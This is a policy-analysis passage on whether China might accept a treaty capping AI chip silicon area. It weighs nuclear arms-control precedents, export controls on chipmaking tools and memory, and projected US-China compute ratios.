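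*Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, cites figures of about 600 nuclear warheads for China, 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. A freeze would preserve those ratios, while equality at China's level would require the other two to cut their stockpiles by more than four fifths. The article also says that China relies on secrecy to keep its small force able to survive an attack, so the inspections needed to verify a limit would weaken its deterrent.

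China's position shifted slightly in November 2026. Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on the 19th and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Portal Obronny notes that their declaration set no ceilings, timetable or means of verification. Xi also called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, a formula Chinese leaders have used since at least 1999. Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last American-Russian nuclear treaty, which had expired in February, and Trump declined.

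An equal-area ceiling set at China's present stock would meet one of China's long-standing conditions, that the larger power make cuts first, because it would limit only the United States. A ceiling above the American stock would resemble arrangements Beijing has refused in nuclear talks, because the United States could keep its lead while China opened its facilities for little in return. China's distrust of inspection should matter less for commercial data centres than for missile silos, but it would apply fully to military computing.

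Some Chinese officials may also see the Cold War precedents as a warning. In the Townhall opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American writer recalled telling a counterpart in Beijing how the superpowers had built up nuclear cooperation. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One remark from an unnamed person is weak evidence of official thinking, but it is a reason not to expect SALT to persuade Beijing as readily as it might persuade Washington.

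#### Whether any official has named a unit

Neither these statements nor the published accounts of the September and November summits mention a ceiling on computing power or a unit for one. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue the two governments agreed on in September is not arms control and has no means of verification or enforcement. Bessent and He Lifeng do not appear to have held their planned follow-up on AI in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal. Officials may have discussed units in private, but on the public record, the claim that Beijing would accept only area as the unit is an inference.

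Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten trade restrictions to bring Beijing to a mutual agreement. If they are right about what China would refuse, an area cap would appeal mainly because second place need not be permanent. For a state cut off from the best chipmaking tools, escaping second place would depend a good deal on whether it could ever get them.

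### Whether looser tool controls could be the price

In 1922 Japan accepted a lower limit on warship tonnage than the United States and Britain in return for restrictions on fortifying Pacific bases. A treaty capping silicon area could similarly compensate China for its less dense chips by loosening export controls on chipmaking tools, which the cap would not cover.

Washington would give up less in this bargain under a binding stock cap, because China could use better tools only to make its chips denser, not to enlarge its fleet. If both states had 3.5 billion square millimetres of silicon, roughly China's present stock, and the United States filled its share with Rubins, China would have about 2.2 million H100-equivalents using Ascend 950s, against 18 million for the United States, a ratio of 8.2 to 1. If new tools and better designs brought Chinese chips up to the H100's compute per area,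 China would have 4.3 million, and the United States would still lead by 4.2 to 1.

The danger for Washington is that China could keep the machines after a treaty ends. The Interim Agreement ran for five years, and Japan needed only two years' notice to leave the naval treaty. If China imported EUV machines and then left a silicon treaty, it could expand its output on dense nodes without restraint. Washington could reduce the risk by releasing older deep-ultraviolet tools first, or by making supplies depend on inspections. ASML would have some leverage after delivery because its machines need its engineers and spare parts. But ASML is a Dutch company subject to Dutch export law, so the United States could not offer the tools by itself.

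In 1972, the year of SALT I, the United States approved the export of 164 American machines for grinding miniature ball bearings to the Soviet Union. Critics later said the bearings had improved the guidance of Soviet missiles and so helped erase the American lead in accuracy, which SALT I did not limit. How much the bearings helped is still disputed, but any proposal to relax EUV export controls would meet the same argument in Congress.

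Neither government has shown any public interest in the exchange. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that the US had taken export controls on national security matters "off the table" in the trade talks. China's list of results from the summit did not mention export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that Beijing had grown more confident of making its own chips. The Straits Times reports that Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200s it was allowed to buy, and that he thought this was because it wanted to build its own chip industry. A government with that aim would probably value tools more than chips, but might hesitate to depend on foreign suppliers for either.

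The politics in Washington are moving the other way. Democrats won control of Congress in November and have signalled they will press for stricter chip controls, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, as SALT II did. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down, and getting no clear answer.

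How much Beijing would demand depends on what it expects without a deal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from an American research firm, projects the ratio between computing power installed in the United States and that available to Chinese firms. Its scenarios concern chip sales, smuggling and rented computing power, with no change in tool controls assumed here:

| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows strongly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows weakly |
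|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, with rented access through American companies | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

An equal-area cap would give a ratio of about 8 to 1 if both sides filled it with today's best chips. If Beijing expected strict enforcement and weak production at home, that would be a large improvement on the 17 to 1 it faced otherwise, and China might sign without any relief on tools. If it expected its factories to succeed, the cap would look like a loss, since the projected ratio without it is 3 or 5 to 1. Tools that brought the ratio down to about 4 to 1 would then only roughly match what China expected to reach anyway.

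Memory might be easier to trade than lithography. Beijing has already asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. Memory exports would help China fill its allowance without making its dies denser, and the United States could stop deliveries if the treaty collapsed. China would keep the chips it had already built but would not have gained the means to make better ones.
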